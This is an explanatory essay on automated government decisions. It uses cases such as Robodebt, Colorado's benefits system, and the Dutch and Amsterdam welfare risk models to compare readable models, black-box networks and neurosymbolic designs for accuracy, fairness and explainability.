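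Idaho used a formula to set care budgets for about 4,000 adults with developmental disabilities. In 2011 some budgets fell by as much as 42%. When the families' lawyers asked why, the state said the formula was a trade secret, and the lawyers obtained it only through the court. The formula was a weighted sum in a spreadsheet, with weights fitted to past spending. Richard Eppink, a lawyer for the families, said officials had discarded two-thirds of the historical records because of errors and fitted the weights to the rest.

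Almost five years after the cuts, a federal judge ruled in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016) that the formula's unreliable results and the state's inadequate explanations violated the constitutional right to due process. A family that received only a lower total could not tell whether to dispute an answer, a weight or the addition.

Idaho's tool was a simple model whose weights were learned from data, not written as policy. The weights fitted into a spreadsheet, and experts could check them once they had it. The tool is therefore a good example of how secrecy can make even a weighted sum a black box, but not of how hand-written rules fail.

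Similar programs are still in use. In *Calculated Need*, Osman, Paul and Weil (2025) found that every American state uses automated tools to help decide who qualifies for home care under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. A person who qualifies in one state may not in another, and many states withhold details of their tools. Osman and colleagues think the main problem is that the thresholds reflect how much a state wants to spend, so even a program with no coding errors can refuse people the care they need.

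### Colorado: programmers who changed the law by accident

In September 2004, Colorado began using a new system to decide claims for food assistance, health insurance and other benefits. By April 2007, programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into it, according to *Technological Due Process* (2008), an article by the law professor Danielle Citron. One rule denied Medicaid to people with breast or cervical cancer based on income and asset limits that were not in any law. Another stopped food assistance for people with past drug problems, contrary to state law. Citron attributes hundreds of thousands of incorrect decisions to the system.

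She explains that a programmer who translates a statute into code has to settle many details, and can change the policy in doing so. An agency would normally have to publish a proposal and consider objections before introducing a new income limit. A programmer who typed one in by mistake skipped these steps, and the program applied the limit to everyone. An official hearing an appeal might then assume that the program had applied the law correctly.

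Citron therefore recommends that agencies publish their code, test it on hypothetical cases, and record which rules produced each decision. She would require officials hearing appeals to explain why they relied on the computer's result. She also wants agencies to automate only decisions that follow fixed rules and leave those that call for discretion to people.

The Catala method, in which a lawyer and a programmer work through a statute together, would catch many errors like Colorado's, because an income limit that no article of law supports would stand out. It would not have stopped Robodebt, because the programmer would have found only that no article permitted averaging, and the department's own lawyers had already told it that.

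### Learned risk scores in the Netherlands

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved both a learned model and a fixed rule. From 2013, the tax authority used a self-learning model to choose which claims officials should check. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority found that the model's use of nationality as an indicator was unlawful and discriminatory.

Under the fixed rule, parents had to pay part of their childcare costs themselves, and if they could not prove that they had paid the full amount, the tax authority reclaimed the entire allowance for the year. A parent who had received €10,000 and was €100 short could therefore owe €10,000. The highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until October 2019. A parliamentary committee condemned the affair in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. The state has since recognised tens of thousands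 of parents as victims.

Without the model, officials would have checked different families, but the all-or-nothing rule would still have led to ruinous demands on those who had paid too little. Removing that rule would have protected families however officials chose whom to check. Accounts that blame the scandal on an algorithm leave out the rule, which did more of the financial damage.

In Rotterdam, a learned model had a larger role. From 2017 to 2021 the city used it to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients a year by their risk of fraud, and investigated people with high scores. The model took 315 inputs, including age, sex and command of Dutch, and combined the results of about 500 decision trees. The city's auditors warned in 2021 that it could produce biased results, and the city stopped using it that year.

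Journalists at Lighthouse Reports and *WIRED* obtained the model and described it in 2023. They tested it on invented people, changing one characteristic at a time, and found that being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch tended to raise the score. Each effect depended on the person's other characteristics and on hundreds of decision trees, so the journalists could not point to a line of code that penalised mothers and had to rely on statistical evidence of bias.

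Both Dutch models scored tables of data, unlike a language model that reads case files, and investigators with access could run them as often as they liked. The models show what can go wrong when an authority learns from past investigations whom to suspect, but they are weak evidence about large neural networks.

### Did anyone read the rules?

Defenders of neural networks can find a good deal of support in this record. Robodebt's central rule was simple division, which ministers, senior officials and lawyers could all have understood, and some did. Murphy (2021), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, thought it should have been obvious to those in charge that many benefit recipients do not have a constant income. Peter Whiteford, a professor of social policy, said in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* that he had warned about the problem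 in 2017 and could hardly believe the government had made such a mistake. The scheme continued for more than two years after his warning.

Being readable also didn't make the rules lawful. Each of Colorado's 900 errors was a clear instruction that somebody could have checked against the statute. To the people who received the decisions, the rules were effectively as opaque as a neural network. Letters to Robodebt recipients did not explain why or how a debt had arisen, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

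The case for rules rests on what happened once outsiders learned how a system worked. The fault in Robodebt was simple. The government assumed, without evidence, that people had earned the same amount every fortnight. A judge could see why that was wrong without a computer scientist's help, and Amato won less than six months after she filed her claim. The court's later declaration for the whole class lists a few conditions, and anyone whose debt meets them knows that the decision was invalid, whatever their other circumstances.

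A court would find it much harder to make such a declaration about Rotterdam's model. It could issue a clear and general ruling that the city may not use sex as an input. But if sex affected the score through other inputs, the court would have to rule on the size of a statistical effect, and an individual woman would still not know whether that effect had led the city to investigate her.

This advantage depends on how simple the fault is, as well as on whether people wrote the rule. Showing what was wrong with Idaho's spreadsheet required analyzing the data behind its weights. The fault in Arkansas, that the program ignored diabetes, is easy to understand, but nobody could have identified it without knowing which of the questionnaire's answers the program used.

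A neural network trained on real payslips could have learned that students and casual workers have uneven earnings, and its estimates might well have been closer to their actual income than Robodebt's plain averages. But Amato's lawyers objected to more than the inaccuracy. Victoria Legal Aid's *An in-depth look at our robo-debt test case* (2020) explains their argument that a "predictive and speculative judgment" about her income could not establish a debt. That objection would apply equally to a network's estimate. A better model might have produced fewer false debts and still been unlawful, and people might have taken longer to challenge it because its results looked plausible.

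### Officials, secrecy and missing appeals

The Robodebt program followed the government's instructions, so almost all the blame lies with people. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) traced how the proposal reached Cabinet. In February 2015 officials told ministers that the scheme would need a change in the law. By early March officials had rewritten the proposal to say that it needed no legislation and would not change how income was assessed. The new version didn't mention averaging, and Cabinet approved it.

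How much officials knew became clear only slowly. In 2021 Murphy saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and preferred to assume a blunder. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. After reading its report, Beach thought there was a case that officials had knowingly or recklessly abused their powers, and that it was stronger for the years from 2017. The parties settled, so no court decided the question. The method was public by then, and the important secret in this case was the legal advice.

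Michigan's officials also had warnings. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer at the agency, testified that he had advised against the logic trees for fraud and that his advice "went unheeded". It is unclear from the court record which director received it. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (Sutton, 2023), a federal appeals court ruled that Geskey and a former director could not be held personally liable to the remaining claimants, because the procedures at issue had not broken any clearly established law.

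In Arkansas and Colorado, by contrast, programmers made mistakes in translating policy into code, and those mistakes were enough to take away people's benefits without any bad intention. MiDAS failed in both ways, through a policy choice to treat silence as fraud and a technical fault that lost records during the move from the mainframe. An authority could repeat any of these mistakes with a neural network, because the network would also receive incomplete records and work towards a target that officials had chosen.

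A weak appeals process allowed the errors to continue. Before Robodebt, if a person did not supply the missing figures, the agency asked their employer or bank. Under the scheme, people had to disprove the debt, often with payslips several years old. Victoria Legal Aid reports that only 1.1% of debts received a formal internal review, and that many reviewers used averaging again.

Even successful appeals changed little for anyone else. Australian tribunals repeatedly rejected averaging, and judges in Michigan repeatedly threw out MiDAS's accusations, but each ruling covered one person. The Australian government could also drop a debt to end a case that threatened its use of averaging. When Madeleine Masterton challenged a debt of A$3,725.04 in February 2019, officials cut it to A$602.87 within a week and later to nothing. They then argued the court had no dispute left to decide. Her lawyers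 needed a second client, Amato, to get a ruling.

An appeal system therefore has to pass its findings back to whoever controls the rules. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended publishing first-instance decisions that raise important legal points and bringing them to the attention of senior officials. It also recommended letting independent experts examine business rules and algorithms. Experts could spot income averaging this way in an afternoon. Examining a large neural network would take them far more work, and they might not be able to tell when they had finished.

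### Why a list of scandals gives no failure rate

Counting these cases can't show whether rules fail more or less often than learned models, because nobody knows how many systems of each kind governments have used. Programs that calculate benefits correctly don't lead to royal commissions, and even the problems of the French income tax program became known mostly through researchers who wanted to run the code themselves.

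Rule-based systems and neural networks also differ in how likely their flaws are to be discovered. In an invented example, 10 of 100 rule-based systems and 6 of 20 neural networks are seriously flawed. If outsiders uncover 8 of the flawed rule-based systems but only 2 of the flawed networks, rules will have four times as many scandals. Yet 10% of the rule-based systems are flawed, compared with 30% of the networks. Scandal counts are likely to mislead in this way wherever faults in rules are easier to prove. They could also mislead in the opposite direction, since journalists may take more interest in a faulty AI system than in a faulty spreadsheet.

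A third gap is that the evidence doesn't compare these systems with human decision-makers. The 44% figure for findings involving Michigan's staff comes from cases that passed through the same system, so it doesn't show how accurate the staff would have been without it. Before Robodebt, Australian officials investigated about 20,000 possible debts a year. The automated scheme raised that to about 20,000 a week, so even if it had been as accurate as the officials, it would have harmed many more people.

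Estimating a failure rate would require a complete list of the systems in use and a random sample of decisions from each, including undisputed ones. Experienced officials would then decide the sampled cases again from the original evidence, without seeing the first result. Michigan's review covered only people the agency had accused, so it could not count cases of fraud that MiDAS missed. The Royal Commission recommended that Australia consider giving a public body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. Such a body could estimate the failure rate if it chose cases at random instead of waiting for complaints.

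## Can a simple learned model replace the network?

An authority can also fit a model to past cases and keep it small enough to read, as Idaho did with its budget formula. Such a model can sensibly replace a neural network only if it is about as accurate, because more mistakes mean more people wrongly refused, audited or kept in prison.

Rudin calls it a myth that people must always give up accuracy to get a readable model. Her argument is about tables whose columns stand for things people recognise, such as age, income or number of previous claims. When such data is well prepared, she says, deep networks and large collections of decision trees often do no better than short rule lists or simple weighted sums. She had worked on many problems in health care, criminal justice and finance and had not found a high-stakes one that needed a black box.

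She adds that readability can lead to better accuracy. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the performance of algorithms run on the same data differed by at most 1%. Her team made significant improvements by reading the models and correcting the errors they noticed in the data. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a contest in which entrants had to build a black box and then explain it. Readable models predicted defaults as well as the black boxes did, and one of them won a prize.

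### Three rules against more than 130 inputs

Rudin's main example is the CORELS list for predicting whether a person will be arrested again, which comes from records in Broward County, Florida:

1. IF the person is a man aged 18 to 20, THEN predict an arrest within two years.
2. ELSE IF the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, THEN predict an arrest.
3. ELSE IF the person has more than three prior offences, THEN predict an arrest.
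4. ELSE predict no arrest.

For a man of 22 with two prior offences, rule 1 doesn't apply because he is over 20, but rule 2 does, so the list predicts an arrest. If he were 24 with the same record, it would predict no arrest. Anyone can check this without a computer, and the list's weaknesses are just as easy to see. It predicts an arrest for a man of 19 with no record, but not for a woman of 19 with three prior offences. A court can decide whether predictions may depend on sex in this way.

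CORELS looks for the list that minimises

share of past cases the list gets wrong + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to remove errors in at least 1% of cases to be worth adding. There are too many possible lists to try one by one, so the algorithm uses mathematical bounds to discard groups of them. It found the best list by this measure for the Broward County data in under a minute.

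Rudin reports that this list and COMPAS, the *Loomis* risk tool with more than 130 inputs, have similar error rates in Broward County, both in wrongly predicting arrest and in failing to predict it. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that COMPAS was about 65% accurate there, and that a weighted sum of age and number of previous convictions was about 67% accurate. So a model that anyone can read still gets roughly a third of these predictions wrong.

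This comparison is only weak evidence about neural networks, because COMPAS isn't one. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin thinks people could read it if its maker published it. But she cites other studies in which standard machine-learning methods and readable ones predicted reoffending about equally well. She also points out that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current offence, and that many judges may not know this. The three rules ignore seriousness too, but a judge who reads them will notice.

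### Why many models can be equally good

Rudin's explanation for such results is that a limited set of data rarely singles out one best model. Researchers call the group of nearly best models the Rashomon set, after a 1950 film whose characters give conflicting accounts of one event. For a family of models F, its best member f* and a tolerance ε, the set is

R(ε) = { f in F : error(f) ≤ error(f*) + ε }

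Suppose the best model gets 330 of 1,000 past cases wrong and the authority would accept ten more errors. Every model with at most 340 errors belongs to the set. Rudin argues that if the set is large and varied, it probably contains a model that people can read. She offers this as a reason to expect readable models in many fields, but doesn't claim it proves that one exists for any particular task. Finding one may also take a lot of computing.

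Equally accurate models can treat individuals differently. Say two models judge the same 1,000 people, make 335 errors each and share 300 of them. Each is then wrong about 35 people whom the other gets right, so they disagree about 70 people. Whether one of those people gets parole may depend on which model the authority happened to choose.

Different models can also lead to different explanations. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) found that several algorithms for fitting additive models, a readable type in which each input contributes separately, gave different insights. An authority that publishes its model's rules is therefore describing how it decides, and shouldn't present those rules as facts about who commits crimes or makes false claims.

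### How an explainable boosting machine works

A short rule list suits an outcome that depends on a few facts. When more facts matter, an additive model is often a better choice. It has the form

g(expected outcome) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a constant, and each input xᵢ has its own function fᵢ. The last sum is optional and covers selected pairs of inputs. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, g is usually log(p/(1 − p)). When the outcome is an amount, g leaves it unchanged.

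An explainable boosting machine learns these functions from many small decision trees:

1. Start with a constant prediction.
2. Take one input, fit a small tree that uses only this input to the errors that remain, and add a fraction of the tree's predictions to the input's function.
3. Do the same for the next input, and go round all the inputs many times.
4. Pick the pairs of inputs that would reduce the remaining errors most, and learn a function for each pair in a similar way.

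The trees for one input add up to a stepped curve, which an official can print as a graph. The model's score is the sum of the values on these graphs, so a list of those values is a faithful explanation.

The tax office's network shows what such a sum can capture. There, late filing (L) added between 12 and 21 points, depending on whether the taxpayer also had a cash business (C) or a large deduction (D). An additive model without pairs has to use a single figure. The model of this kind that fits the network's eight scores best, by squared error, is

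score = 3.25 + 17.25 L + 29.25 C + 14.25 D

where each letter is 1 if the return has that feature and 0 if it doesn't.

| Unusual features | Network | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 3.25 |
| L | 22 | 20.5 |
| C | 28 | 32.5 |
| D | 13 | 17.5 |
| L and C | 46 | 49.75 |
| L and D | 31 | 34.75 |
| C and D | 49 | 46.75 |
| L, C and D | 70 | 64 |

The additive model gets every score wrong, by up to 6.75 points, but it makes the same decision as the network about all eight kinds of return, because only the last kind scores 50 or more in either model. The office could replace the network and tell each taxpayer exactly how many points late filing adds to the score. But if the office used the scores to decide whom to audit first, the replacement would change the order. The network ranks a cash business with a large deduction above one that filed late, and the additive model reverses them.

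Adding the three pairs brings every score to within 0.4 points. That isn't surprising with seven adjustable numbers for eight scores, but pairs can also make a large difference in real data. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, tested explainable boosting machines on hourly bicycle rentals, and adding pairs reduced the typical error from 99.8 rentals to 49.4. The effect of the hour probably depends on whether it is a working day, and a separate curve for the hour can't express that.

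Koike also argues that these models are less readable than their reputation suggests. Their curves can be so jagged that a specialist can't compare them with what is known about the subject, and including pairs of inputs adds many more graphs. Koike's own model adds up 15 smooth hills or valleys, each depending on at most two inputs. Its error on the bicycle data was 66.0, so the simpler shapes reduce accuracy somewhat.

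### How far behind are readable models?

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, the largest study of readable models, tested sixteen methods on 216 datasets but compared them only with each other, so it can't show whether one could replace a neural network. It is more useful to an authority that has already decided against a black box. Explainable boosting machines and formulas found by an automated search generally did best at predicting amounts. No method was consistently ahead for yes-or-no outcomes, so the authority would have to try several.

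In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning models, including black boxes, on 20 datasets and found "no strict trade-off". This means that readable models don't always perform worse, but an authority still needs to know how large the gap is for data like its own.

Four recent papers report figures that help answer this question. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) used a survey of 442,067 Americans to predict who had had a heart attack. In *FlagGAM*, Zhao and Welsch (2026) tested models on six common datasets, including personal income and German credit records. In *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles*, Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko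 (2025) predicted household income from survey answers. In *XNNTAB*, Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) included the harder tasks of recognising forest types from map data and the phases of hand gestures from movement data.

| Prediction | Readable model | Black box | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past heart attack | 0.843 | 0.844 | AUROC |
| Income above US$50,000 | 0.921 | 0.928 | AUROC |
| German credit risk | 0.792 | 0.815 | AUROC |
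| Household income | 0.50 | 0.55 | Share of variation explained |
| Forest type | 0.844 | 0.942 | Macro F1 |
| Phase of a gesture | 0.448 | 0.638 | Macro F1 |

AUROC is the probability that a model scores a random person with the outcome above a random person without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Macro F1 combines how many cases of each type a model finds with how often its labels are right. A perfect score is 1. The readable model for heart attacks, personal income and credit is an explainable boosting machine. For household income it is a set of ten rules, and for forests and gestures it is a single decision tree.

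The gap is negligible for heart attacks. For credit, the black box would rank the riskier borrower first in about two more of every hundred pairs of borrowers. A lender might care about that difference, but an authority that has to justify each refusal might reasonably prefer the readable model. The boosting machine in that comparison also had no terms for pairs of features, which probably put it at a disadvantage.

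In the gesture data, by contrast, each case consists of 32 measurements, which presumably reveal the phase of a gesture only in combination. Seet and colleagues likewise expect additive models to lose accuracy when interactions among many inputs dominate. Elhadri and colleagues nearly closed the gap, reaching 0.634, with a network whose last step adds up features that short rules describe. But a gesture activated 32 such features on average, and their method can't always find a rule for a feature, so it is doubtful that a person could follow the decision.

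The accuracy of a readable model also depends on how hard people search for one. Liu and colleagues fitted one small decision tree to the household income data, and it explained only 28% of the variation. A collection of 500 trees explained 55%, but writing it out would take 32,000 rules. The researchers then used an optimisation method to pick ten rules from the collection and shorten many of them, and these ten rules explained 50%. An authority that had tried only the small tree would have wrongly concluded that a readable model could explain only about half as much as the full collection.

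In the heart study, the choice of inputs mattered far more than the choice of model. Two inputs, a diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan, often result from a heart attack, so they can't help warn anyone beforehand. Removing them lowered the AUROC of all ten models by about 0.05, and the best and worst models then differed by less than 0.005. A fraud model could have the same fault if one of its inputs recorded something officials do only once they suspect fraud. People are more likely to notice such an input in a model they can read.

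### Networks trained on invented tables

When Rudin made her claim, the most accurate models for tabular data were usually collections of decision trees, such as those built by XGBoost and CatBoost. Neural networks called tabular foundation models, which *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes, have since overtaken them. Developers train one large network on a huge number of computer-generated tables. A user then gives it past cases with known outcomes along with the new cases, and it predicts the new outcomes without further training.

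TabArena, a public benchmark of 51 datasets, ranks methods with Elo ratings, as in chess. If one method's rating is higher by d points, the share of datasets on which it should win is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

In *TabArena* (2025), the best explainable boosting machine had a rating of 1,292, compared with 1,432 for CatBoost with default settings and 1,569 for the best neural network. At those ratings, the network should beat the explainable boosting machine on about 83% of datasets. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) gives newer ratings of 1,382 for tuned CatBoost and 1,747 for the foundation model EXAONE-Tabular, which should therefore beat CatBoost on about 89% of datasets. Ratings from the two papers aren't directly comparable because the set of competing methods changed.

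Elo ratings depend on how often a method wins, so a tiny advantage on every dataset produces a very high rating. The differences in score are more modest. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports average scores over 49 datasets of 0.854 for TabPFN, a foundation model, and 0.828 for XGBoost. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that a later version, TabPFN-3, beat CatBoost on 13 of 14 datasets about loan defaults. But in the medical data of *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), TabPFN-3 scored higher than XGBoost on diabetes (0.842 against 0.828) and lower on a set of hospital records (0.792 against 0.819).

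Rudin's claim therefore needs qualifying. For many tables, some network is now more accurate than any readable model, usually by a few hundredths. The heart study is an exception. It tested two foundation models directly against an explainable boosting machine, and neither was better by more than 0.001. The boosting machine scored 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while the stronger foundation model took about 19 minutes.

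An authority would also find these networks unusually hard to explain. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) notes that researchers still understand very little about how the networks compute their predictions. The network also reads past cases along with the new one, so a claimant's result depends directly on other people's files, and replacing some of those files could change the result even if the weights stayed the same.

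Rudin proposed two rules for such choices. The stricter rule would forbid black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. The weaker rule would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. The benchmarks support at least the weaker rule, because the gap ranges from nothing to almost 0.2 and nobody can tell in advance how large it will be on a new task.

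### Why the claim stops at images and free text

A column headed "monthly income" means the same thing for every applicant, but the top left pixel may show sky in one photograph and part of a bird in the next, so a rule about its brightness would be useless. Rudin accepts that a short list of pixels makes no sense as an explanation and that deep networks have large advantages with images. She suggests building networks that compare parts of a new image with parts of known examples, and says early versions came close to the accuracy of ordinary networks.

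Simple models have a similar problem with text. A model that gives each word a fixed weight is easy to read, but it treats "my son moved out and my daughter stayed" and "my daughter moved out and my son stayed" as identical. The difference matters if the son's age affects the benefit. Rules about word order would help with this sentence, but claimants can express the same fact in many other ways.

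Before a simple model can be used, a person or another model has to turn the image or letter into meaningful columns. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (Schwartz, Berton and van Erven, 2026) describes a system that does this with photographs of 200 species of bird. A network estimated 112 named characteristics of each bird, and a decision tree used them to name the species. When the tree's answer was likely to be unreliable, the photograph went to a second network. The tree classified 57% of the birds itself, and overall accuracy matched that of a system in which another network did the tree's job. But even for those birds, people can follow the decision only from the characteristics onwards. If the first network misjudges the shape of a beak and the tree names the wrong species as a result, people can see how the tree used the beak shape but not why the network misjudged it.

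### A path can include conditions that don't matter

Readable models can mislead even when the data are simple. People usually explain a decision tree's result by listing the answers on the path that led to it. In 2020 Yacine Izza, Alexey Ignatiev and Joao Marques-Silva showed that such a path can be far longer than the real reason. Suppose a tax office uses this tree:

1. Did the taxpayer file late? If yes, audit. If no, go to question 2.
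2. Is there a large deduction? If yes, audit. If no, go to question 3.
3. Is it a cash business? If yes, audit. If no, don't audit.

The tree audits every taxpayer with a cash business, whatever the other answers. If such a taxpayer files on time and claims no large deduction, the path to the audit includes those two conditions as well as the cash business. A letter that listed all three would wrongly suggest that filing on time counted against the taxpayer. If the tree had twenty questions of this kind, a taxpayer could receive a list of twenty conditions of which only the last mattered.

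The office can shorten the list by removing one condition at a time and following every route that the remaining conditions allow. If all those routes end in an audit, the removed condition was unnecessary and can be left out. A computer can do this quickly, even for a large tree. Izza and his colleagues found unnecessary conditions in the trees that widely used programs built from most of the datasets they examined.

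The CORELS list has the same weakness. A 19-year-old man with five prior offences falls under rule 1, which mentions his sex. But a 19-year-old woman with the same record would also be predicted to be arrested, under rule 3, because anyone with more than three prior offences gets that prediction. If the man saw only rule 1, he might appeal on the ground of sex discrimination without knowing that the appeal couldn't change his result.

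### A readable model can still be unfair

The explainable boosting machine in the heart study found 89.0% of men's past heart attacks but only 75.4% of women's. XGBoost had almost the same gap, so readability neither caused nor prevented it. Bin Tareaf and colleagues could see in the readable model that sex affected the score partly through its interactions with age, general health and smoking.

They then edited the model to reduce the gap, which averaged 12.8 percentage points over repeated runs. Deleting every term that involved sex reduced it to 4.3, because other inputs still acted as substitutes for sex. It fell to 1.0 only when they also gave women and men different constants. Giving the two sexes different thresholds worked about as well, and it also worked for XGBoost without anyone having to interpret the model. As the arithmetic of group fairness would lead one to expect, the repair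 increased the difference between the sexes in how often a warning was right, from 3.8 to 7.0 points. A public authority would also need a legal basis for treating the sexes differently.

Amsterdam tested a readable model, an explainable boosting machine called Smart Check, to choose which welfare applications to investigate. The city wanted to avoid repeating the discrimination of earlier Dutch systems. Journalists from *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* obtained several versions of the model and described the project in 2025.

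The developers trained Smart Check on about 3,400 past investigations, using 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefit claims. They left out sex, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes because these can reveal ethnic origin. In tests, the first version still wrongly flagged applicants with a migrant background more often than others. The developers changed how much weight each past case had in training, and the difference largely disappeared in further tests.

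The city tried the model on real applications for three months in 2023. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often than other applicants. It also flagged more people than the city had hoped, and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. The city abandoned the model later that year.

Smart Check's graphs could show officials how each of the 15 facts changed a score, but not who would apply the following spring or which of those applicants would turn out to have made a mistake. The rate of wrong flags in each group depends on both. The city found the problem by trying the model on new cases and counting the errors. A neural network would have needed the same trial, and one trained on the same 3,400 investigations would have inherited any bias in how officials had chosen whom to investigate.

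## Can fixed rules make the decision while a network reads the evidence?

Simple models need a table of facts, but claimants send payslips, letters and photographs. An authority could divide the work, so that a neural network reads the documents and something people can follow makes the decision. Researchers call such combinations neurosymbolic. Three designs matter for public decisions:

- A network turns documents into facts, and a rule base decides from those facts.
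- A network predicts named concepts, and a simple model decides from the concepts. This is a concept bottleneck model.
- A language model drafts rules from a legal text, and people correct them before the authority uses them.

### The case for combining them

Gary Marcus, a critic of deep learning, defended hybrids in a debate that MIT Technology Review published as *A debate between AI experts shows a battle over the technology’s future* (2020). He argued that networks have no way to represent what a bottle is or what it does to other things. Symbolic systems can reason about such knowledge, but he conceded that they usually cover too little because people must write so much of it by hand. His opponent, Danny Lange of the software company Unity, compared symbolic AI to building a mechanical horse. Lange expected networks with enough data to learn abstractions that work well even though people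 can't interpret them.

Networks have improved a lot since then, which favours Lange on accuracy. But a public authority has to give reasons, so abstractions that nobody can interpret are a problem even when they work well. Artur d’Avila Garcez (2025), in *AI beyond ChatGPT*, addresses this concern more directly. He argues that putting a human in charge of an opaque system isn't enough, because the human must also be able to intervene and to ask what would happen if something changed. This requires an explicit description that lets people reason about a change without making it. He also expects neurosymbolic systems to have parts that people can verify and fairness requirements written in logic. His article is an opinion piece, so evidence for these claims has to come from experiments.

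### One claim, from payslip to letter

Suppose a parent with two children applies to the benefit office. The payslip shows gross pay of €1,620 a month and net pay of €1,300. The office counts net pay, and its limit for three people is €1,400, so it should grant the benefit. But the network picks out the gross figure.

| Step | What happens | Can anyone explain an error here? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The parent uploads a payslip and two birth certificates | Yes, by checking the file |
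| 2 | The network writes "income: €1,620" and "people: 3" | **No** |
| 3 | Rule 1 sets the limit at €1,400 | Yes, by reading the rule |
| 4 | Rule 2 compares the two amounts and does not grant the benefit | Yes, by reading the rule |
| 5 | A program puts the facts and rules into a letter | Yes, by reading the program |

The letter tells the parent that an income of €1,620 is above the limit of €1,400. This explanation is faithful, since the engine did compare those two numbers, but the income figure is wrong. An official can see that the network recorded the wrong figure at step 2, but not why.

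The parent is still better off than if a network had made the whole decision, because they know what they earn and can point out the mistake. An official can then correct one number and run the rules again. This works only if the letter lists every fact the rules used. If the network had overlooked a birth certificate, the parent couldn't tell from a letter that mentioned only income.

*Explainable Rule Application via Structured Prompting* (2025) describes a design that makes step 2 easier to check. The model first marks the relevant passages, then states which legal terms apply and why, and a logic program then applies the rule. An official who saw the words "gross pay" marked on the payslip would find the mistake in seconds. The model's stated justification is less useful, because it may not be the real reason for its choice. *CPUNeSy* (2026) describes a system of this general kind and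 warns that a model can misread a contract or a clinical note even when the inference that follows passes verification.

### How reading errors spread

Say a claim depends on ten facts and the network reads each correctly 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is

0.99¹⁰ = 0.904

So 9.6% of files contain at least one false fact, or about 19,000 of 200,000 claims a year. With thirty facts per file, the share rises to 26%. To get all ten facts right in 99% of files, the network would have to read each fact correctly 99.9% of the time.

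Many errors don't change the decision. An income of €900 misread as €950 is still below the limit. If one false fact in four changes the decision, the chance of a wrong decision is 1 − 0.9975¹⁰, or 2.5%, and about 4,900 claims are decided wrongly.

Real errors also cluster. Suppose 5% of claimants send handwritten documents, and the network reads 90% of the facts in those documents correctly, compared with 99.47% in everyone else's. The average is still 99%, but 65% of the handwritten files contain at least one false fact, compared with 5% of the others. An authority that checked only the average would miss this difference, and the people affected might well be older or work for small employers.

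People make mistakes with such claims too. In SNAP, the American food assistance programme, the payment error rate was 10.62% in fiscal 2025, according to Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*. That figure counts overpayments and underpayments, not misread facts, so it can't be compared directly with the 9.6%. Most states with high error rates will soon have to pay part of the cost of benefits, which gives them a reason to automate. Pennsylvania already uses a service called Document AI to catch bad uploads before they reach a caseworker, as Civic Tech Chat's *Six Weeks to Launch* describes. This is a cautious use because a caseworker still handles the claim.

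An office could also show claimants the facts before it decides and ask whether the facts are right. Unlike Michigan's MiDAS, it should not treat silence as agreement.

### Tests on tax cases

*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tested this first design on 100 invented cases under nine sections of the US tax code. Experts had already translated the sections into Prolog, a language for logical rules, so the model only had to translate each case into Prolog facts. It was given five similar translated cases as examples.

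GPT-5 calculated 76 of the 100 tax bills correctly on its own and got 24 wrong. With the rule engine, it got 86 right and 9 wrong, and produced no usable answer for 5. The experts' facts and rules solve every case, so the 14 failures with the engine came from the model's translation of the cases.

The researchers then accepted an answer only if two runs agreed. Errors fell from nine to six, and unanswered cases rose from five to ten. In the six remaining errors, the model had reached the same wrong amount twice, so reading a document again is a weak safeguard. Comparing two different methods worked better. When the older GPT-4.1 had to get the same result from the rule engine and from its own calculation, it made no errors but left 53 cases unanswered, which an authority would have to pass to staff.

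Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, used the same cases and also made new versions by changing amounts in both the law and the cases. These are the percentages of tax bills that four of their twelve models got exactly right:

| Model | Alone, original | Alone, changed | With rules, original | With rules, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 | 15 | 82 | 80 |
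| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70 | 54 | 83 | 84 |
| GPT-5.1 | 82 | 66 | 83 | 77 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81 | 73 | 88 | 81 |

On the original cases, the rule engine helped the weakest model a great deal but barely helped GPT-5.1. Some models had probably seen these cases in training, since they had been public for years and Gemini 3 Pro could usually tell the original wording from near-copies. When the amounts changed, the rule engine clearly helped all four models. This matters to a tax authority because parliament changes the amounts every year.

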